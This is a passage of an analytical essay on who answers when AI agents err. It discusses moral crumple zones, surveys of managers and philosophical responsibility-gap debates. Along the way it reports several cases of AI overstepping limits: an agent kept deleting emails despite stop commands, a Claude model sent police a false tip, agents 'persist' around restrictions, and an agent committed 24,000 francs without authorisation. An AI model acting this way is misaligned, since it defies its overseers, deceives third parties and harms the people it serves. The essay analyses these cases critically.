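Yue noticed the deletions as they happened and sent several commands from her phone telling the agent to stop, but it kept deleting until she shut the process down by hand. Unlike the kitchen company's coordinator, she had both the authority to stop the agent and the knowledge that something was wrong. The software's developers could have given her a way to stop it by making deletion impossible without her confirmation, whatever the agent's memory contained.

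Yue publicly called it a rookie mistake. She said she had become overconfident because the same setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. This is a plausible case of the complacency that reliable automation encourages. But she had given the right instruction before the agent started, so her taking the blame does not show that the mistake was mainly hers.

### A false tip to the police

The best-documented of these incidents occurred during Anthropic's own testing. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), the company disclosed that Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*,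 the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

On 18 July the model filled in the site's tip form. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. It left the name and contact fields blank, as the Greek news site reporter.gr notes in *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία*. This complied with the ban on entering personal data, so the model may have broken none of the specific prohibitions, though that depends on how one reads the ban on destructive submissions.

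Anthropic was in the best position to stop this. It wrote the instructions and ran the automated process, and it could have blocked submissions to outside sites. The police could do little because they could not have known that an AI model wrote the message. Their system marked the tip as spam, and homicide investigators never received it. The police did not explain what triggered the spam label.

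Discovery took much longer than in the other cases. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* gives the sequence from the police department's statement. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, and stopped the testing process. It told the police nine days later, on 7 October, and they then found the tip in their own records. The evidence was split between the police, who had a message with no sender, and Anthropic, which had a trace that nobody had examined for this kind of mistake.

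The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable, but said there was no sign of unauthorised access to their systems. Anthropic said the incidents in its report had minimal real-world impact, but that it did not want to play down the findings, because the same behaviour could do much more harm as models become more capable. The company notified the agencies affected and briefed the White House.

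Anthropic's general explanation does not fit this case very well. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), carrying an Associated Press report, says that the company attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. In Philadelphia there was apparently no restriction on forms to work around. Huang's three levels explain the case better. Anthropic had authorised the model to try out tasks on web pages, and its list of prohibited operations did not rule out sending a false statement to the police. Anthropic says it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely and has built tools that detect and block it automatically.

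### The Minab school strike

A strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. It raises the question of what a human decision amounts to when people must make so many of them. Newsweek reported in November that Maven, Palantir's military targeting system, had helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages one target every 86 seconds or less, but many people may have been working at once, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on the school. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, and neither the cause nor any role for Claude, which Maven reportedly used at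 the time, has been established. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

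## Whom organisations blame

An organisation often has to decide who is accountable for a failure before anyone knows its cause. The easiest person to find is the one who approved the work. At the kitchen company, the log lists the coordinator beside the calendar change, but not the manager who gave her six agents or the designer who left the dates out of the prompt.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human nearest to an automated system can end up taking the blame for an accident they had little control over. The crumple zone of a car protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, but here the human protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame. Elish allows that this may happen unintentionally.

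One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, as it should have, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. A backup supply failed because someone had left its valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed their position. The operators concluded there was too much water in the system and shut off the remaining pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

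The operators made the accident much worse by shutting off the pumps, so they were not simply scapegoats. But they had no direct reading of the cooling water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. The plant's managers had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble but had kept the reactor running. They had also saved time and money by having workers cut corners when testing valves. Yet within two weeks the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident "primarily on human error" in a front-page headline. The presidential commission that investigated found systemic problems, but it too wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish observes that "human error" in such reports generally means operators' errors and leaves out designers' errors.

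Formal rules can have the same effect. American regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they misread the situation and crashed. The autopilot had done what its certification required, so under those rules only the pilots could have failed. An approval prompt can protect a builder in a similar way, because the product worked as advertised if the agent asked before it acted and the coordinator clicked "approve".

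### What would count as evidence

Elish shows that operators can be blamed for failures they only partly controlled. She does not show how often this happens, because she chose accidents that illustrate the idea and drew her evidence about blame mainly from press coverage and official reports. A fair test would start with failures chosen without regard to who was blamed. One group of assessors would judge how much each party could have done to prevent the failure, and another would record who lost a job, paid or apologised. Her idea predicts that operators would suffer more of the consequences than their share of control justifies. It would explain much less if most operators with little control escaped blame, or if those who were blamed usually had good information and enough time.

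An experiment could test this more directly. People would read about one failure, such as the missed oven installation, in versions that differed only in what the supervisor's screen showed. If they blamed her almost as much when the dates were hidden as when they were displayed, that would support Elish. If they blamed her far less when the dates were hidden, that would suggest that observers do consider how much control she had once they know about it, and that the problem is what they are told.

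Elish herself describes a case in which blame fell on the machine and its manufacturer rather than on the technicians operating it. In the 1980s, a computerised radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician quickly typed a certain wrong sequence of commands, the machine delivered radiation but indicated that it had not, so the technician delivered more. The lawsuits targeted the manufacturer, and a New York Times headline attributed the overdoses to a "computer mistake".

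She gives two reasons for the difference. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had blamed the manufacturer. Patients' reports of pain were also the technicians' only sign that anything was wrong, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island could see that the plant was malfunctioning. If she is right, supervisors of AI agents should be blamed less for silent errors discovered late than for visible failures that make the news the same day. An approval log could weaken that protection, because it records who approved the action, however late the error is discovered.

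Companies differ in whom they blame when agents fail. Amazon attributed its outage to user error, while Replit's chief executive said his company's agent should never have been able to delete the database.

### What managers and workers say

Business leaders disagree about who should answer for an agent's mistake. The *2026 AI Adoption Report* is an annual study by the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and the consulting firm GBK Collective. According to Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?*, it surveyed more than 1,000 managers, directors, executives, owners and founders about "consequential" AI errors. About a quarter held the employee using the AI responsible, and similar shares chose that employee's manager and the company's risk team. Around 10% chose the vendor, and about as many were unsure.

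Many respondents worked under rules that require a human decision. *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, an article about the same report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh, says that 48% of the managers let AI do work only if a person approves it before it takes effect. Another 35% use AI for suggestions or drafts, and 17% let it act alone with monitoring or spot checks. Even when a rule establishes who must approve the work, people can evidently still disagree about who is accountable for the result. Jeremy Korst, a co-author of the report, told Bloomberg that when he asks senior leaders who is responsible, the most common reply is that they have never thought about it.

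UAI Notícias' *Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA* (2026) reports that three in four American IT executives surveyed in May 2026 expected IT leaders to be held responsible if an AI agent broke company policy, exposed data or harmed a customer. That was more than twice the share who would blame the vendor. Almost a quarter thought they would have to resign or step aside after a serious public incident. Workato, which sells software for controlling companies' AI, commissioned the survey of 1,001 executives, all at vice-president level or above in organisations with more than 1,000 employees.

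About six in ten of these executives also agreed that IT had never formally approved most of the agents in use at their organisations. If their predictions are right, a moral crumple zone can form well above the person who clicks "approve", because an executive would lose their job over an agent that another department had installed without asking. However, Workato has a commercial interest in executives worrying about this, and the executives were only predicting what would happen to them.

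Asana, a company that makes work-management software, surveyed 2,025 office workers in the United States and Britain in 2025. A third didn't know whom to contact when an AI-related issue arose, according to ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability*. Even if a company has a clear policy on who answers for an agent, an employee who doesn't know whom to call can't stop a mistake from spreading.

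All three surveys measured people's opinions or expectations, but their questions differed. Wharton asked who should answer for an error, while Workato asked who would. A coordinator might think her manager should answer for the missed oven installation and still expect to take the blame herself.

Wharton's even split also does not prove that companies lack rules. If a third of companies always held the employee responsible, a third the manager and a third the risk team, a survey with one respondent per company would produce an even split even though colleagues agreed. Researchers would have to put the same case to an employee, her manager and the risk team at one company to find out whether they disagree. They would need records of discipline, dismissals and pay decisions after real failures to find out whom companies actually blame.

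The way an incident is described can also assign blame before anyone asks who was responsible. Entrepreneur repeats an account from an executive at Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software. A worker at a large American retailer used AI to automate customer emails, and a mistake in the instructions led it to send false refund and cancellation notices to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours. The mistake was the worker's, but someone also allowed untested instructions to be used for emails to that many customers, and the account does not identify who.

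### The same errors under three labels

What an employer calls an AI agent may affect how supervisors see their own responsibility. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Thirty-one per cent said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their employer listed AI agents on its organisation chart or a similar chart of who does what.

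About a week later, the managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents that contained planted errors. Those in human resources checked job descriptions and those in finance checked budgets. The researchers randomly assigned each manager to one of three stories about who had written the drafts:

- an AI tool that the manager had recently started using
- ALEX-3, an AI employee that had reported to the manager for six months and appeared on the department's organisation chart
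- Alex, a human employee in the same position

The documents were identical, so any difference between the groups had to come from the label or from chance. The analysis included the 813 of 857 participating managers who passed an attention check.

The main measure of review quality was the F1 score, which combines precision (P), the share of a manager's flags that marked real errors, with recall (R), the share of planted errors the manager flagged:

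F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

A manager who flags every line would have high recall but poor precision, and one who flags only a single obvious mistake would have the opposite. Both would have low F1 scores.

In the full sample, the AI-employee label had no significant effect on any main outcome. The average F1 score was 0.48 with the AI-tool label and almost the same with the AI-employee one, and the estimate makes an average fall of more than about 0.04 unlikely. However, roughly a quarter of the managers in the AI-tool group later misidentified who had written the drafts, which could have diluted any effect.

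The results were different among managers whose organisations already had AI agents on an organisation chart. The AI-employee label lowered their F1 score by 0.07 from 0.44, or 16%, and the share of planted errors they caught fell from 37% to about 30%.

These managers also asked for a second reviewer more often. The researchers had expected most managers to ask when nothing was at stake, and nearly all did. In anticipation, they had planned a second version of the question with a prize. Managers who requested a review gained raffle-style tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors, and lost tickets if they had caught more. In this version, requests in the subgroup rose from 50% with the AI-tool label to 72% with the AI-employee label, a relative increase of 44%.

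The managers divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, their organisation's leaders and the AI system. In the subgroup, the AI-employee label lowered the managers' share from 51 points to about 42 and raised the AI system's from 19 to about 27.

Wiles interprets the extra requests as a way of avoiding the work, and is quoted in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* as saying that managers were "just kind of kicking it down the road". The data are also consistent with a kinder interpretation, because these managers had missed most of the errors and so were right to ask for help under the rules of the task. The AI-employee label made the subgroup's requests match their performance more often. With a careful second reviewer, the organisation may catch as many errors as before, but it has to pay two people. It may catch fewer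 if the second reviewer relies on the first.

### How much the subgroup result can bear

If the share of managers with AI agents on a chart was the same in the experiment as in the survey, the subgroup had about 190 people, or a little over 60 for each label. A few unusually careless or careful reviewers could shift the average in groups that small. The difference in the label's effect between the subgroup and everyone else was significant at the 1% level for requests for review, at the usual 5% level for the F1 score, and only at the looser 10% level for the shift in accountability.

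Wiles and colleagues report this comparison for 24 outcomes, including attitudes such as excitement about AI. Four of the comparisons were significant at the 5% level, while about one would be by chance if all 24 were independent. But the four overlap. For example, recall is part of the F1 score, so those two results count as little more than one piece of evidence.

It is unclear whether the team had planned to look at this subgroup, which matters because researchers who examine many subgroups will sometimes find an effect in one by chance. The team registered the experiment in advance. The public entry, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the three labels and the main outcomes but doesn't mention organisation charts, and the detailed analysis plan it refers to is not public. The managers answered the question about charts before they saw any label, so the label could not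 have influenced their answers.

The researchers also did not randomly assign which organisations put AI on a chart. Managers in the subgroup more often worked for very large companies and held more junior positions, and twice as many said their leaders presented AI as a teammate. Any of these differences could explain why the label affected them. Wiles and colleagues checked daily AI use, the technology industry and company size, and none produced the same set of effects. But in smaller companies, the AI-employee label did shift 5.5 points of accountability to the AI system, and the statistical evidence for this shift was stronger than in the organisation-chart subgroup. Managers may therefore shift responsibility to an "AI employee" even in organisations that have never put one on a chart.

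The comparison with the human employee supports the researchers' explanation. If managers in the subgroup reviewed any subordinate's work less carefully, the label "Alex" should have lowered their scores too, but it did not. The explanation is also plausible because a manager whose company has no AI employees may treat ALEX-3 as made up for the experiment, whereas one who works with such agents already has a habit to follow.

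The result is a good reason to repeat the experiment in companies that list AI agents on their organisation charts, but a poor basis for predicting that any company's reviewers will lose 16% of their accuracy. Some summaries have dropped the qualification. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a notice from the consulting firm where several of the researchers work, cites a study of more than 1,200 managers and reports that they found 18% fewer errors when the AI was an "employee". It does not mention that the effect appeared only in a subgroup, or that the full sample showed none.

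Throughout the experiment, the managers assigned the largest share of accountability to themselves. When the drafts came from an AI tool, they gave themselves an average of 59 of the 100 points, the AI system 14 and their organisation's leaders 5. They had 20 minutes for five documents, a limit they had not chosen. People outside the task might have divided the points differently, but these supervisors assigned little responsibility to those above them even when they could do so anonymously and without penalty.

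### The accountability wedge

Wiles and colleagues call the gap between who seems responsible and who can face consequences an "accountability wedge". A manager may see an AI employee as responsible for its errors, but the company cannot discipline it, and any penalty falls on people or the company. Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that an AI "can't be hired or fired".

Some managers already talk as if an AI agent could answer for itself. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass reports that one manager told the researchers people ask "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" when the company's agent, Kevin, gets something wrong. Another manager accepted that nobody would give the AI a low performance review, but said of an error that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology".

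In the wedge, supervisors take less responsibility for the agent's work than their employer will later demand, whereas in the moral crumple zone, other people assign the supervisor more responsibility than her control justifies. One company can easily produce both errors. If the kitchen company had introduced its scheduling agent as a colleague called Kevin, the coordinator might have checked its dates less carefully because they seemed to be Kevin's job. After the missed installation, her manager would still find her name in the log and could blame her.

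### Formal and real authority

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole described a similar mismatch in 1997. In Wiles and colleagues' summary, formal authority is the right to approve a decision, while real authority is effective control over it, which comes from initiative and information. A board of directors, for example, may have the right to reject a budget but approve whatever the finance director proposes, because only the finance director has studied the figures.

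Suppose the coordinator approves 100 changes in a day and reads the emails behind 20 of them. She has formal authority over all 100 but real authority over at most 20, because she will approve whatever the scheduling agent proposes for the other 80, right or wrong. An approval log records only her formal authority, so an organisation that assigns blame from the log will treat all 100 approvals alike.

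Some of the real authority the coordinator lacks goes to the agent. Her manager and the builder also hold some, because her workload and the design of the prompt affect how many decisions she really controls. If she had time to read 60 emails but chose to read 20, she also caused part of the loss of control.

A worker may have sensible reasons for not checking an AI's work. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI, or give it to an AI and check the result. The value of her output to her employer depends on whether the task succeeds, the cost of checking, and the employer's accountability for failures. She may weigh these differently. If checking takes up her afternoon while her employer is held accountable for most mistakes, she has a reason to check less than her employer would like.

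An employer could hold supervisors responsible for every error they miss, but this works less well as agents improve. In research described in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that motivating people to oversee an AI system becomes harder and more expensive as the system becomes more reliable.

A simplified calculation, which is not their model, shows why. Let c be what one careful check costs the supervisor in time and effort, p the chance that the check catches an error, and b what she gains by catching it, whether a bonus or an escape from punishment. If she considers only her own gains and costs, a check is worth her while when:

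b > c/p

If a check costs a coordinator the equivalent of £2 and one check in 50 catches an error, an incentive of £100 per error is enough to make checking worthwhile. If only one in 5,000 catches an error, she needs £10,000. Many people check carefully out of professional pride or concern for the customer, so real supervisors will not follow this calculation exactly. But an employer that relies on the threat of blame has to increase the penalty for each missed error as errors become rarer, and there is a limit to how much it can penalise a coordinator for one wrong date.

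## Whether anyone is morally responsible

An employer can punish a supervisor for a missed error whether or not she deserves it. For more than 20 years, philosophers have disagreed about whether anyone deserves blame when a machine that works out its own course of action causes harm. Cases where no one does are called responsibility gaps. If the missed oven installation is one, it would be unfair to blame the coordinator, her manager or the agent's builder.

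### The argument for a gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), began with the usual way of assigning blame for machines. A manufacturer specifies what a product will do, and the person who uses it accepts responsibility on those terms. If someone burns down his house while using a candle normally, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Machines that learn upset this arrangement, because they have no fixed specification for the user to accept. The argument can be set out in three steps:

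1. A person is fairly to blame for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to choose differently.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
3. When such a machine does harm, therefore, nobody may be fairly to blame.

One of Matthias's examples is a set of lifts that learn the traffic patterns of an office tower by trial and error. A lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at considerable cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but it could not have predicted this wait.

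Matthias thinks that adding a supervisor does not solve the problem, because a person often cannot keep up with the machine or would cost too much. He discusses software that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. If an expert could check every result, nobody would need the software. Similarly, the coordinator would save little time if she reread every email behind every calendar change. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thinks is unrealistic, or find a way to deal with harms for which nobody is to blame.

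This argument applies even to an AI agent that doesn't learn on the job. The agent works out its actions anew for each goal, so nobody can predict how it will read a particular email. But people can often predict the kind of error it will make. If the scheduling agent misreads one date in a thousand and handles 100 dates a week, it will misread about five a year, though nobody can say which. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they offer no guarantee against any single error. Yet people can deserve blame for risks they know only in general. A driver with worn tyres is to blame when the car skids, even without knowing on which bend it would happen. Much of the later dispute is about whether such general knowledge is enough for blame.

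### Many hands

A harm can lack an obvious culprit even when no learning machine is involved. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. Helen Nissenbaum later applied the idea to computing. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that identifying who is responsible becomes harder as systems become more complex.

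In the problem of many hands, people collectively have the knowledge and control needed to prevent the harm, but each person's share is small or hidden. In the case that worried Matthias, the people involved could not have predicted what the machine was about to do even if they had pooled everything they knew.

The missed installation looks mostly like a problem of many hands. The agent builder knew that the prompt left out the dates. The manager knew that the coordinator had six agents and a phone to answer, and the supplier knew which day the oven would arrive. Together they knew enough to prevent the mistake, although none of them could have predicted that the agent would misread this email.

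### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the usual term covers four problems:

- In a culpability gap, nobody fairly deserves blame for a harm. This is the gap Matthias described.
- In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their own decisions to one another. For example, a doctor may be unable to tell a patient why diagnostic software reached its conclusion.
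- In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body, perhaps because a private contractor controls the software behind the decision.
- In an active responsibility gap, the people who design, manage or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

An organisation can have one of these gaps without the others. Everyone at the kitchen company might agree that the manager was to blame, even though the coordinator could not tell the restaurant why the agent had chosen April. If the manager had never considered whether six agents were too many, a gap in active responsibility also existed before anything went wrong. Compensation would close neither gap, and the law can sometimes require it without finding anyone at fault.

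Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose to address all four through "meaningful human control", which has two conditions. The tracking condition requires the whole system, including its people and procedures, to respond to the reasons of the people whose purposes it should serve. Baum and colleagues explain that a system tracks a reason if changing the reason would change the system's behavior. They also distinguish immediate reasons from broader ones. A self-driving car may brake for every pedestrian and still not respond to its owner's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. The scheduling agent responded to an immediate reason, matching the calendar to the supplier's email, but failed to serve the broader purpose of having a technician present when the oven arrived.

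The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can and cannot do, recognises that they may have to answer for its behaviour, and is able to do so. The kitchen company may have had no such person. The coordinator accepted that the schedule was her job but did not know how the agent read dates. The builder's engineers could have known this, but they may never have thought of the company's appointments as their concern.

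These conditions can apply to people other than the one nearest the machine. In 2018 an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona, with a human operator on board. The legal process treated the operator as the one in control, because she could have intervened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this too simple. Uber chose to test features that were not yet safe on public roads, and Arizona's authorities allowed it because they wanted to attract technology companies. Both therefore seem to share some of the moral blame, and both owe an explanation to the victim's relatives and the public. Blaming only the operator would make her what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

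The tracing condition is mainly a guide to design and is less useful for assigning blame afterwards. If nobody at the company met it, the company should have arranged things differently, but that doesn't establish who failed to do so.

### Philosophers who reject the argument

Some critics deny that control is missing. Himmelreich (2019) argues that a commander controls whether an autonomous weapon inflicts unwarranted harm if they have a real choice about deploying it and only deployment carries the risk. A superior can then be responsible because they are in command, even if the weapon selects its own targets. The same reasoning would point more to the manager who put the six agents to work than to the coordinator who was told to supervise them. But it deals only with control, and a commander or manager who had good reason to believe the system was safe might still have an excuse.

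Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that no one deserves blame for some of the harms autonomous machines cause, so no blame is missing in those cases, and that people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for the rest. They think the real problem is control, because a machine should not pose more risk than is morally acceptable.

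Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller make a similar case by comparing autonomous weapons with bridges. A bridge may collapse even though everyone involved took all reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. They argue that society can accept the same of AI if the builders have made failures as rare as is technically feasible and no individual bears an unfair share of the risk. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but reply that the comparison assumes settled standards of care, which exist for bridges but are still disputed for AI. They also doubt that experts should set the standard alone, since a profession may favour its own interests. The objection is particularly strong for supervision, because without an accepted limit on how many agents one person may oversee, a company can call almost any workload reasonable.

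Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may occur but sees little reason to worry about them, according to his critic Marc Champagne in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025). The most obvious worry is that people who cannot be blamed will stop trying to prevent harm. Königs answers that anyone who was negligent, reckless or malicious is still to blame, whatever the machine did. People therefore still have a reason to take care, and a gap remains only when they have done so.

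Champagne replies that a responsibility gap is bad by definition, just as a calamity is, so nobody can coherently accept that gaps exist and be unconcerned. This settles little, because Königs could call the same event "a harm for which nobody deserves blame" and ask again what is wrong with it. Champagne also argues that taking care beforehand cannot help if a machine is truly autonomous, because its maker has no say in what it decides. But Champagne uses "autonomous" in a strict sense that resembles free will. The scheduling agent's builder could have made it ask about ambiguous dates, so this second argument does not apply to the kitchen company.

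In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard argues that AI creates no gap in moral responsibility. He therefore rejects both the pessimists who want to halt AI systems and the optimists who want to bridge the supposed gap. He sees moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. It includes asking people to justify what they did, as well as blaming them. The weakness of this approach is that a practice can adapt and still be unfair, as when a company adapts by blaming whoever clicked "approve".

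### Too many people to answer

Maximilian Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, rather than the shortage people usually complain about. This holds if responsibility means answerability, an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to the people it harmed.

Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over and kills a child through no fault of his own. He does not deserve blame, but it would be callous of him to say that the accident was bad luck and nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an account of what happened, even if he can only say that he did his best and it was not enough. Kiener concludes that a person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that type of harm. He calls this "strict" moral answerability because it does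 not depend on fault.

Engineers, testers, managers and users may all meet this test after one accident. Each is then fully answerable, because one person's responsibility does not reduce anyone else's. But a victim cannot realistically question everyone, and picking out a few would be arbitrary. Kiener suggests that someone suitably placed can resolve this by volunteering to answer. At the kitchen company, the manager could phone the restaurant and explain the mistake without waiting for anyone to decide whose fault it was.

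Many philosophers would object that an explanation cannot replace blame. Kiener replies that once people reliably demand and give answers, it is unclear what further need blame would meet, although an inquiry may still find someone at fault. This reply is persuasive for accidents in which everyone took care. It is less persuasive when a company saves money by overloading its supervisors, because the company could explain itself after every failure and change nothing. There is also a practical danger for the coordinator, who is answerable for the mistake even if she is blameless. Colleagues who hear her explain it may assume she made it.

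### Gaps worth having

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. People sometimes face choices in which moral considerations conflict and every option wrongs someone. Handing such a choice to a machine can relieve people of the burden of making it and living with it afterwards, but only if they accept that nobody will be to blame for the result.

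Suppose two restaurants will each lose a week's income unless the kitchen company's only free technician comes on Monday. The coordinator might reasonably be glad to let an agent choose. The misread date was different, because no values were in conflict and one answer was correct. Most errors in scheduling, coding and payments are like this, so Danaher's argument excuses few of them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue for limiting responsibility gaps, because people have less reason to make a system safer when they can more easily escape blame.

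### Whether haste is an excuse

None of these positions was designed for a supervisor who could have prevented the error but was in too much of a hurry. Baum and colleagues make a helpful distinction between justification and excuse. Conduct is justified if it was not faulty, and excused if it was faulty but blame would be unfair, for example because the person did not know something they could not reasonably have been expected to find out.

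The coordinator did not know that the date was wrong, but she could have opened the supplier's email in a few clicks. Haste therefore excuses her only if her ignorance was blameless. Philosophers call blameworthy ignorance "culpable ignorance". In a 1983 paper, Holly Smith described a doctor who harms a patient with a treatment he believes to be safe. He would have known it was unsafe if he had read his medical journals. Smith called the earlier failure a "benighting act" because it left him ignorant when he treated the patient. Philosophers disagree about whether such a doctor is to blame for the treatment itself or only for neglecting the journals, but both views trace the blame to that earlier choice.

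In the coordinator's case, that choice might be her agreement to supervise six agents. She would be to blame for agreeing only if she could have seen that six were too many and could have refused without undue hardship. A new employee who is given six agents on her first morning meets neither condition. A freelancer who takes on ten agents to bill more clients probably meets both, so being busy does not excuse him. An employee who notices that she has begun to approve changes without reading them, and tells nobody, is a harder case. She may have been unable to refuse the work, but warning her manager might have caused her very little hardship.

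The same test applies to the manager who imposed the workload. By the fan-out estimate, the coordinator could supervise fewer than five agents, even without a phone to answer. The manager could have worked this out by asking how long a review took. A manager who never asked cannot easily use ignorance as an excuse, because assigning a feasible workload is part of a manager's job.

The manager may have been under pressure too, perhaps from a director who had cut the staff. Gideon Rosen argues from cases like this that if ignorance excuses unless it is culpable, blame must eventually rest on someone who knowingly did wrong, and we can rarely be confident that anyone did. His critics reply that people can be to blame for ignorance they could reasonably have avoided, even if they never knowingly neglected anything. A manager who sincerely never thought about review times may escape blame on Rosen's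 view, but his critics would blame the manager for not thinking about them. The critics' view fits ordinary judgements about work better, since few people would excuse a building manager who had never thought about fire exits.

Matthias gives the example of a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars from Earth. Signals take 20 minutes each way through a sandstorm, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody would blame the technician, and society bears the loss. The coordinator also had too little information and too little time. But unlike the distance to Mars, her workload and what the prompt would show were someone's choices. Her excuse may be as good as the technician's without leaving a responsibility gap, because it shifts attention to the people who made those choices.

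How much haste excuses a reviewer also depends on how easy the error was to see. If the prompt had shown the old date, the new date and the supplier's email side by side, a phone call would be a poor excuse for missing the conflict. Even then, a company should not assume that any careful person would have caught it. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the planted dangerous command, even early in a session. A high failure rate does not excuse the individuals who fail, but it is evidence that people cannot do the task reliably.

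### How responsible overseers feel

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how restricting people's choices affects their sense of responsibility. In a simulation, 274 people watched a delivery drone encounter ten critical situations. In each, they had seven seconds to choose an action or reject all those offered. An AI system offered them either all six possible actions or only four, two or one. In the last situation, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure.

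People with only one available action felt less responsible than those with more. They also felt they had contributed less to the crash and understood it less. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six. Much like someone facing an approval prompt, the one-action group could only accept or reject what was proposed. Across the experiment, people rejected all the available actions in fewer than 2% of decisions, perhaps because rejection could not save the drone. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices", which keep a human formally involved without letting them prevent the harm.

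The experiment measured how responsible people felt, which can differ from how responsible they were. Everyone had the same seven seconds, so the experiment cannot show whether haste changes how responsible people feel. But it suggests that adding an approval button will not necessarily make a supervisor feel responsible for the result.

### The chance to take precautions

People with a good excuse may still have a duty to answer for what they did. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects to this idea, called strict answerability, because he thinks people must have had the opportunity, in the situation, to respond to the reasons against what they did. Baum and colleagues adopt Kiener's reply that an earlier opportunity to take precautions is enough.

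*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a case based on a New York Times report. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, which he had never authorised. He could not have stopped the agreement as it happened, but he could have told the agent beforehand not to commit any money. On Baum and colleagues' view, that is enough to make him answerable, whether or not he is also to blame.

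The coordinator may have had even less opportunity to take precautions than Heyneman, who was asleep but had set his agent's task himself. She could perhaps have told her agent how British suppliers write dates, but if she could not change its permissions, redesign the prompt or reduce her workload, only other people could have taken most of the useful precautions. Baum and colleagues insist that organisations must treat the time and attention oversight requires as "non-negotiable". An employer who withholds that time still needs an explanation for the error, and has made it harder for the supervisor to give a good one.

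### Where the answers differ

The positions are easiest to compare in two versions of the case. In the original, the coordinator is overloaded and the prompt hides the dates. In the other, the company has tested the agent, given the coordinator a manageable workload and shown her the dates. She checks with reasonable care but still misses an unusual error.

| Position | Overloaded, dates hidden | Everyone took reasonable care |
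|---|---|---|
| Matthias | Nobody is to blame for the misreading itself if nobody could predict it | Nobody is to blame, and this is a serious gap |
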